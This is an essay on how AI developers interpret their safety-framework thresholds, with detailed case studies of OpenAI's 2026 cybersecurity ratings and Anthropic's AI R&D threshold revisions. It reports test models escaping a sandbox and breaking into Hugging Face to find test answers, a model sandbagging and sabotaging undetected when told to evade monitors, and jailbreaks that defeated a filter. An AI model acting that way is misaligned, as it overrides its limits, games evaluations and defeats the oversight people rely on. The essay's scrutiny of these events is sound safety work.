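The lawyer might also take "significantly" in its statistical sense. Scientists usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20, and whether a difference passes that test depends partly on the number of volunteers. With 50 in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in four. The lawyer could then truthfully write that the trial found no statistically significant uplift. With 500 in each group and the same percentages, chance alone would produce such a gap less than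 one time in a thousand.

This reading is the worst. The model is equally helpful in both trials, so a developer could stay under the threshold by recruiting fewer people. The reading also relies on a technical sense from another field, much as the OLC took its standard for "severe pain" from laws on health benefits. A small trial with no significant result does not show that a model is harmless. With 50 volunteers in each group, the usual confidence interval runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 27.

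The lawyer could argue more strongly that completing a single step does not produce a weapon, and insist on measuring end-to-end success. If the steps are equally hard, and success at one tells you nothing about success at the next, the chance of completing all five is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 410, with the model and 1 in 3,125 without it. The lawyer would say that practically every novice still fails, while the cautious assessor would say that success has become nearly eight times as likely, so that if 3,125 people tried, about eight would succeed instead of one.

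Both rely on an assumption that the trial did not test. If the same able volunteers would succeed at every step, 30 percent would finish the project with the model and 20 percent without it. The developer could find out by having each volunteer attempt the whole project, which would take longer and cost more.

The measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Suppose a third group uses a rival's free model and succeeds at 28 percent of the steps. The new model's uplift is still ten percentage points by Google DeepMind's method, but it is two by Microsoft's, which includes free models in the comparison.

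The better reading is probably that this model does significantly help. The threshold is about help, and a person can get a great deal of help and still fail. It is meant to bring in safeguards before anyone succeeds, so the share of novices who fail matters less than how much the model increases the number who succeed. But an honest assessor could hesitate, because the volunteers did not have to obtain restricted materials or deploy anything, and Anthropic's wording is about making or obtaining a weapon "and" deploying it. The Frontier Model Forum's summary of the industry's thresholds uses "or", which would make the same trial stronger evidence.

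Anthropic has little to gain from reading this threshold narrowly, because it has already committed to maintaining the protections that go with it. The choice of measure matters more to a developer that has not yet built those protections.

### Words that make a threshold easier to meet

Some wording makes doubt count against the developer. One of Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels, a lower tier of thresholds, covers models that could evade oversight. A model reaches it when, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". If the threshold in the invented trial were worded this way, the lawyer could no longer rely on the lack of a statistically significant result with 50 volunteers in each group. He would have to show that the model did not help much, which he could not do with a result that allows for a gain of 27 points.

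"Rule out" is also open, because it leaves unclear how sure the company must be. Meta uses the phrase for models that may be hiding their behaviour from tests, and adds "with reasonable confidence", which clarifies it only a little. Google DeepMind does not use the phrase in its weapons thresholds, which a model meets only if it provides the uplift.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach some time before a critical level. If a model reaches one but the company judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the company's response may include "updating the alert threshold". That makes sense when a test proves too easy, but a company that merely wanted to stop the alerts would do the same.

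To assess cybersecurity risk, Meta first gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and does not release it in that form until harder tests are complete, so a delay in testing also delays the release. The weakness is that a model scoring 74 percent in every category counts as moderate risk or lower and needs no harder tests, and Meta chooses the challenges that determine the score.

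Under the 2025 version of Meta's main standard, a model reached the high or critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a lawyer could nearly always find another way the catastrophe might have happened. In April 2026 Meta changed the wording to "substantially contribute", which covers many more models. The same revision also softened the consequences, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level and from "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations" at the critical level. The two changes may work well together, because a developer has less reason to read a threshold narrowly if crossing it means adding safeguards rather than shelving the model. They also allow Meta to release a model it would previously have had to keep back, if it decides the safeguards are sufficient.

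## OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds in 2026

How narrowly a developer interprets a threshold may depend on what it must do once a model crosses it. In 2026, OpenAI had to decide three times how to interpret its cybersecurity thresholds, each time because a model had become good at hacking.

### The High and Critical definitions

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". This includes models that automate either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the "discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The concern at this level is that the kinds of attacks that already happen would become much more common.

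A model meets the Critical definition if it satisfies either of two clauses. The exploit clause covers a model that, without human help, can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" by finding and building zero-day exploits "of all severity levels". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attack clause covers a model that, given only a broad goal, can plan "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" and carry them out from start to finish.

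At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model from theft and, before release, guard against misuse by customers. For "large-scale internal deployment" it also needs safeguards against misalignment, in which the model acts against its developers' intentions. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

The framework's appendix describes safeguards and security controls for High models in some detail but has no equivalent for Critical models. OpenAI had no Critical models when it published the framework in April 2025.

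### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass all three of the company's warning tests for hacking ability. One tests whether a model can carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

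OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, though it had grounds to argue that the test results were not enough. It considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an attack and stop it. The model also completed none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate set run by Irregular, an outside security company.

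The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, said that this rating required misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI had released the model without them. It alleged that the release broke California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

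OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant that a model needs these safeguards when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without a human directing them. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability.

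The words "in conjunction with" appear in a table in OpenAI's framework that lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. In the risk column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI warns that a model with both strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get around the systems that contain and monitor it. The safeguard column requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy.

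A reasonable argument supports OpenAI's reading. The safeguard column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so a reader could take each safeguard as the answer to a risk in the neighbouring cell. The only risk there that calls for misalignment safeguards is the one that involves autonomy. This context is a much closer guide to a phrase's meaning than the health-benefits laws the Justice Department's lawyers consulted in 2002.

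But two other parts of the framework count against this reading. A second table has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which requires a misalignment safeguards report for a model that is High in any category. If the cybersecurity duty also depended on autonomy, it would add very little to that general rule. The appendix is a bigger problem for OpenAI. It lists several ways to show that misalignment safeguards are adequate, including tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously. That option would be unnecessary if the duty applied only to models that can act autonomously.

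On the more natural reading, OpenAI could have met its duty by proving that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, but on the system card's reading it had no duty unless the model had autonomy. The difference mattered because OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It was monitoring its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

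Some of the evidence also suggested that the model could work alone for a long time. Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, saw it still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI took the simulated attacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". A company spokesperson told Nolan that the substitute tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that experts inside the company, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

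OpenAI assumed that the model could hack at the High level because it could not rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it did not yet have evidence of it. If OpenAI had applied the same rule to autonomy as to hacking, it would have had to put the safeguards in place even under its own reading of the framework.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account from the Midas Project's side, reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed. They are probably right, although the wording is unclear enough that an honest person could disagree. OpenAI may have meant in 2025 what it wrote in 2026. But it first published that interpretation in the release document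 for the first model it affected, and the interpretation excused the company from work it had not finished. This fits the definition of narrowing, whatever the motive. To its credit, OpenAI published both its interpretation and the weaknesses of its monitoring, whereas the OLC kept its reading of "severe" secret for nearly two years.

California's attorney general could have tested the interpretation. The office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. As Gallagher points out, no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases a model, and the law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

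### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July OpenAI tested how well several models could attack software. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and turned off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The models escaped from the environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

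OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released and rated High. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Many copies of the two models worked on separate test problems and pooled their findings, though OpenAI had not meant them to communicate. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the copies ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained administrator-level access and copied private code. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems.

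Several outside experts thought the incident met the Critical definition. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Calvin said it looked "awfully like" Critical, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said it was Critical on a plain reading. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked if the incident did not cross it. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models met the standard, a spokesperson said a thorough review was under way and did not answer the question.

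### Whether the models were Critical

OpenAI could most easily have denied meeting the threshold under the exploit clause. Johnston himself pointed to the clause's phrase "of all severity levels". If it means that a model must have shown it can exploit the most serious flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of the core of an operating system, the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify. Other copies of OpenAI's models did gain that kind of control of one of OpenAI's own machines on 19 July, but they used a flaw that was already public, so it was not a zero-day. Taken completely literally, the phrase would even exclude a model that found only devastating flaws and ignored minor ones, which cannot be what OpenAI meant.

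The word "many" is also open to interpretation. The models used previously unknown flaws against OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face, and they got into a few accounts and one application elsewhere. A lawyer could argue that two main victims are not many. An assessor who cared about the rule's purpose might answer that a model able to break into two well-run companies in a week could probably break into more.

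The word "hardened" invites a circular argument, because a lawyer can cite a successful break-in as evidence that the target was not hardened. The definition of High strengthens this argument because it says "reasonably hardened", which implies that "hardened" alone requires stronger defences. A lawyer might add that a site for sharing AI models is not a "critical system" in the way a power station is. However, OpenAI's description of the Critical risk includes attacks on "military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure", and the models had attacked OpenAI's infrastructure.

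None of this helps much with the attack clause, which doesn't include the words "many" or "of all severity levels". To meet that clause, a model must use a novel strategy against a hardened target, given only a broad goal. When OpenAI disclosed the incident, it wrote that advanced models could find and exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems". OpenAI's technical report concluded that agents working together could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The models chose Hugging Face as their target without being told to attack it.

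OpenAI could still have argued that the test told the models to attack software, which is more specific than a broad goal, and that many copies working together achieved what one copy might not have alone. The second argument is weak, because the framework is supposed to measure what a model can do with the best available tools and settings. On an ordinary reading, the research model probably met the attack clause.

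OpenAI never announced a finding either way. On 28 July it promised to review the matter with the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework once the investigation was complete. The technical report mentions the Safety Advisory Group near the end, as one of the bodies overseeing the repairs, but does not rate the research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, does not rate it either, though it calls the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledges that the company's models are reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". On 1 September OpenAI called another model the first it had designated Critical, so it had not given the research model that designation before then.

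One possible explanation is that the framework did not clearly require OpenAI to decide. It applies to every frontier model that the company plans to release. It also covers "significant" agents in internal use that substantially advance what AI can do, and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. Only a small number of employees used the research model. If nobody assesses a model, the wording of the threshold makes no difference, just as the sixty-day limit has no effect if a president decides that hostilities have not begun.

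In this case, the missing decision did not leave a dangerous model running. OpenAI shut down its work with that family of research models by 23 July, locked the files away, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research model and others derived from it. These measures were stricter than any it later applied to a model it called Critical. But without a decision, the public got no official answer about what "many" and "hardened" mean, in a case where the facts were unusually well documented.

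The intrusion also reopened the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. Johnston told Nolan that the models in July "clearly" had long-range autonomy, since they had reportedly operated on their own for days, and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI admitted that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running during those tests. It estimated that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the safeguards Midas demanded in February might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI could have argued that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", and the monitors might still have been off.

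### Astra

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion in its next case. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. The results that led to this conclusion were only a few days old. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, and a White House official described the delay to Axios as voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks.

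On 1 September OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm designation. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks.

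Anyone who wanted to keep Astra below the threshold could have relied on the same wording as in July. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's announcement does not go through the severity levels one by one. The company's own summary of the definition left out "of all severity levels" and referred only to flaws "across many well-protected systems". OpenAI read the definition broadly, although doing so was against its commercial interest.

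This is evidence against the idea that a developer will always interpret an open threshold narrowly when a valuable model approaches it. The rating also burdened OpenAI. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research from the new security work, and estimates that monitoring a model takes about a fifth as much computing power as running it. Some of this burden came from the Hugging Face incident rather than the rating. The incident also made a narrow reading harder to defend, because experts had spent two weeks explaining in public why a less publicised model looked Critical. It is therefore uncertain whether OpenAI would have read the threshold as broadly without the incident. It might have, since in February it resolved its doubts about GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability in the same cautious way, with much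 less attention on it.

### "Sufficiently minimize"

When OpenAI officially designated Astra as Critical, it also announced its judgement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release, so the designation no longer prevented a launch. The model came out two days later as GPT-6 Astra, four weeks after the first warning.

The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model, or continue developing one, if the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. But "sufficiently" is as open to interpretation as any word in the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and may consider the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, can act without their participation, and makes the final decision unless the board reverses it.

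Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it paid testers to attack an automated filter meant to block dangerous hacking requests. They found six techniques that defeated the filter on all six sample requests, and the UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still found the risk "sufficiently minimized". It argued that such techniques are hard to discover, that it could detect and ban people who used them, and that it would quickly fix the flaws they exploited. These are fair points, and layered defences do not need every layer to be perfect. But the word "sufficiently" is loose enough that another assessor could have cited the same test results for the opposite conclusion.

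OpenAI published stronger results for Astra. The model refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving about one request in twelve for the other filters to catch. The company also recreated the situation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without its normal safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. At launch, OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

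OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, where the monitors look for signs of trouble. When OpenAI's researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without the internal monitors catching it. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this when it told the model to evade. It regards training the model to behave well as the main protection and monitoring as the backup, but that backup was less reliable for Astra, the first model for which the framework required more than High safeguards.

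Outsiders can't easily judge whether these results were good enough, because nobody outside the company knows what result would have been too poor. The framework requires OpenAI to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but the announcements of 1 and 3 September give only scores. There was also no published Critical standard to compare them with. OpenAI had to work out what a Critical model required while it had one waiting for release, when people are most likely to settle on a standard they can meet.

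An older rule was stricter in form. When OpenAI (2024) released its o1 model, the company's framework allowed it to release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower. Staff rated the risk after safeguards by running the capability tests again on the protected model. This was closer to an operational criterion, since the tests produced a score. OpenAI abandoned the method in 2025 as flawed, with some reason. A model that refuses a dangerous question in a test may still answer when someone asks more cleverly, so a low score could have been falsely reassuring.

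The judgement call therefore did shift, from whether Astra was dangerous to whether its protections were adequate. This is better than denying the danger, because Astra got new safeguards that the company had to describe, whereas a model below the threshold might have been released with ordinary ones. But a Critical rating is no longer a very severe test of a developer's willingness to rule against itself if the developer can also decide, in the same week, that its protections are adequate.

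### The promise to halt

In August, OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra, though readers of the framework might have expected it to stop entirely. Most of the pauses were in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by being rewarded for successful attempts.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | Some of these runs, once they had new controls |
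| Two weeks after the Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's | Smaller-scale work, afterwards and under stricter controls |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Astra work that met them |
| As of 18 August | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning, and many other Astra workloads | Smaller training runs and tests |
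| From 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run |

The two-week pause was the one that made headlines. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) presented it alongside the framework's commitment to pause development at the Critical level. But OpenAI said the pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, which it had traced to its own models on 20 July. If the pause began soon after that, it was over, or nearly over, before OpenAI concluded anything about Astra. The measures that followed the Astra finding were the pause on work that fell short of the new controls and the longer delay to the largest runs.

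OpenAI did not "halt further development" of Astra in the ordinary sense of the words. It kept training and testing the model in environments it judged secure enough. It also restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, four days before it formally designated the model as Critical.

OpenAI could point to the second half of the sentence, under which the duty to halt lasts only until the company has "specified" standards that would be sufficient. Read literally, this only requires writing the standards down, and OpenAI listed its new controls in the same announcement in which it first raised the possibility that Astra was Critical. On that reading, the halt could have begun and ended on the same day. OpenAI could also argue that the duty had not arisen before 1 September, because until then it had only failed to rule Critical out. That would be hard to reconcile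 with its decision in February to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out.

The literal reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework, which requires adequate safeguards during development, not just a description of them. A fairer defence of OpenAI is that it applied the purpose of the rule. The danger in developing a Critical model is that it might escape or be stolen, and a secure environment reduces that danger. Some of the continuing work was also safety testing, which a complete stop would have prevented, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. Even so, OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt, and it did not publicly explain how slowing down in 2026 satisfied that promise.

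### Later decisions

No regulator has announced a decision on the February allegation, so OpenAI's reading of "in conjunction with" has been neither officially approved nor rejected. In February, the company promised to make the condition explicit in a later version of the framework. In August it promised further changes to bring its new safeguards together and to reflect what future models could do. The published text is still the April 2025 version. It has the old wording on misalignment safeguards and no Critical standard, and it still says that OpenAI expects to revise it before any model becomes Critical.

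The condition may soon matter less. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. It would be hard to argue that a model sold for that purpose lacks long-range autonomy.

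## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's most contested threshold concerns whether AI is speeding up AI development, which is harder to observe than the hacking abilities at issue in OpenAI's disputes. The worry is that models able to do AI research would help build better models, which would do the research even faster, and that the other dangers on the company's list would then arrive before anyone had prepared for them. Anthropic rewrote this threshold three times between February and July 2026. In November it told investors that it had met the threshold.

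| Version | In force from | What has to happen | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (AI R&D-4) | May 2025 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher | One junior employee |
| 2.2 (AI R&D-5) | May 2025 | One year brings two years' growth in effective training compute | The average for 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
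| 3.1 | April 2026 | Models could replace the whole research staff, or AI capabilities improve at double the rate | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.1 | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate seen without such help |

### The entry-level researcher

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two thresholds for AI research and development (R&D). A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reached AI R&D-5 if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in the computing power used for training, where doubling the efficiency of the training method counts the same as doubling the computing power.

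AI R&D-4 is hard to test. It requires a model to fully automate a junior researcher's job, so one that did nine-tenths of the job would still fall short. Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once a model could do such tasks, the company needed other evidence to rule out the thresholds.

Under the policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would also "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

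On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It admitted in the same notice that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult", as it had already written about Opus 4.5, and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Some of the evidence came from surveys of Anthropic's staff. In one system card from this period, employees who used Claude heavily reported a median productivity gain of 2x and an average of more than 3x. They knew the work better than any outsider, but they were judging a product their employer wanted to release. An earlier METR study had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Even if Claude does double a researcher's output, that doesn't show whether it could do a junior colleague's job alone.

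In May METR (2026) criticised the staff survey, including its sample size, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had published the report in February, as one of its periodic accounts of the dangers of all its models and what it is doing about them. In it, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research was very low. METR did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", which relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR criticised the argument but did not find that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

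A stricter assessor might have applied the rule for doubtful cases and treated Opus 4.6 as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic's determination was still consistent with its policy, because the company had conceded only that ruling out the threshold was getting harder, not that it was unable to do so. It also had little to gain from a lenient answer. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required a level of security called ASL-3, which Anthropic had already adopted, and a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and the one for Opus 4.6, published on the day of the determination, covered much of what the written case would have required.

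### Two years of progress in one

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. It replaced both thresholds, including the one based on an entry-level researcher, with a single threshold for AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. The working definition was a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

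This was much harder to meet than AI R&D-4. A company might replace its junior researchers with a model long before the model doubled the pace of the whole field. Anthropic had also just written that it was struggling to rule out the lower threshold. When critics complain that developers move the line, they mean amendments like this one, which removed a threshold as models approached it.

Anthropic did keep most of what the lower threshold was for. Under version 3.0, it has to publish a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, whether or not any of them has crossed a threshold. That duty used to depend on a difficult determination. Anthropic also added a separate threshold for models that have enough access and independence inside an AI company to sabotage its work. The public lost a clear answer on whether Claude could replace a junior researcher, but it probably got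 more information about the risks.

In version 3.0, Anthropic also changed the burden of proof by adding the words "we determine" to the threshold. If Anthropic is unsure whether a model meets the threshold, the model now counts as below it.

### 9, 27 and 81

Readers noticed that the February wording could refer to an AI that doubles researchers' productivity or to one that doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve. On 2 April Anthropic announced that it meant the rate of improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) includes a worked example that shows how much the choice matters.

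Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. A normal year then multiplies effective scale by 3 × 3 = 9, and two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. To double the rate of progress, AI has to bring about that 81-fold increase in a single year.

Suppose AI doubles the speed of algorithmic research while the supply of chips grows as before. In a year, algorithms improve by a factor of 9 (3 × 3) instead of 3, and computing power still grows by a factor of 3, for a total of 27. A normal year brings a factor of 9, and 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5, so the year has brought one and a half years of normal progress. On Anthropic's reading, that is only halfway from the normal rate to double, although AI would have crossed the threshold if "double" meant the speed of algorithmic research.

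If computing power keeps growing at its usual pace, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in the year to bring the total to 81-fold. That is normally three years of algorithmic progress, so AI would have to triple the speed of algorithmic research. Researchers' productivity would probably have to more than triple, because, as Anthropic notes, "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress". For example, ten times as many experiments may yield only a few times as many useful ideas.

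The figures from 2025 lead to a similar result. Anthropic estimated that in an average year between 2018 and 2024, computing power grew 4.2 times, algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient, and improvements made after the main training added a factor of 3, for a combined increase of about 35 times. If AI doubled the pace of everything except the growth in computing power, the increase in one year would be about 296 times, or 1.6 years of normal progress. Two years of normal progress in one year would be an increase of 35 × 35 = 1,225 times, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

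On its website, Anthropic wrote that neither of the updates it made that day in April would "significantly change the substance of the policy". In the policy's changelog, it called the changes mostly clarifications but added that the new definition "involves some substantive changes". The changelog is more accurate. Staff had already reported that Claude doubled their productivity, so Anthropic's own evidence came closest to meeting the reading it rejected in April.

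Anthropic's reading is still the more natural one. The February wording was about compressing AI progress, and AI R&D-5 had used the growth of effective compute, which measures progress rather than each researcher's output. A critic who called this narrowing would have to argue that most people understood "two years of AI progress" to mean two years of work.

Version 3.1 also added a second way to meet the threshold, which was to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of the human staff's. It changed the baseline from the rate of progress between 2018 and 2024 to the rate that Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". It also required that automation, and not extra staff or chips, plausibly account for much of the doubling.

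The new baseline is more relevant but harder to check. Researchers can look up how fast AI improved between 2018 and 2024, but they can't observe how fast it would be improving now if Claude did not exist.

### The second baseline

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and made the threshold harder to meet in two ways. Progress now has to be double the rate expected without AI and double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. In April it was enough that a continuing trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", but since July this has to seem likely.

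Anthropic gave its reason in the changelog. People had asked whether a developer would cross the threshold if AI progress were constant or slowing down, but still "dramatically faster than it would be in the absence of advanced AI tools". Anthropic decided that such a developer would not.

Suppose a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of capability without help from AI. Research has since become harder, and the models would now gain only 4 points a year without AI, but with it they still gain 10. Progress is two and a half times what it would be without AI, which is enough under the April wording. Under the July wording, the models would have to gain 20 points a year, twice what they used to gain without AI.

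Whether this makes sense depends on what the threshold is for. Anthropic wrote that it should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning a runaway process, and a steady gain of 10 points a year is not one. But Anthropic also connects the threshold with the danger that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments, and may be capable of manipulating the evidence. In the invented case, where AI accounts for 6 of every 10 points of progress, that danger would be fully present even though the threshold would not have been crossed.

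The historical baseline gives assessors a number from the past to compare with, rather than only a guess about a world without Claude. They would still have to agree on which past years had no significant help from AI. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) expects developers to modify a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Anthropic changed this threshold before announcing any crossing. The next Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July, only a week after the new wording took effect.

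### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published that report on 14 August. The 186-page document disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems.

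On the threshold, Anthropic told the public that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared this with Anthropic's later view. The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it also believed that its models had been "a key factor" in keeping the faster trend going.

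Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report, which METR had access to. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa and Zinner both report that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version.

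"Less than a factor of 2" is a true description of 1.97, but a reader would hardly guess from it that the number was so close to 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. In the policy's own example, progress at 1.97 times the normal rate would multiply effective scale by about 76 in a year, and the threshold is 81. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. Anthropic rounded more loosely in 2025, when it gave the mark for AI R&D-5 as a 1,000-fold increase, which works out to only 1.94 times the normal rate.

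METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also considered it plausible that those models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

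The two sides were close on the facts but disagreed about how to treat the doubt. Anthropic privately thought it plausible, but less likely than not, that it had crossed the threshold. Under the current wording, the threshold did not count as crossed because the company had not determined that it had met it, but it might well have counted as crossed under the 2025 rule for doubtful cases. In February, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. By that standard, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as crossed in August.

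I would be unfair to call the public statement a cover-up.

Anthropic had let METR read the private version, knowing that METR would publish its opinion of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called in September for the industry to slow down, and named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern.

### METR's estimate

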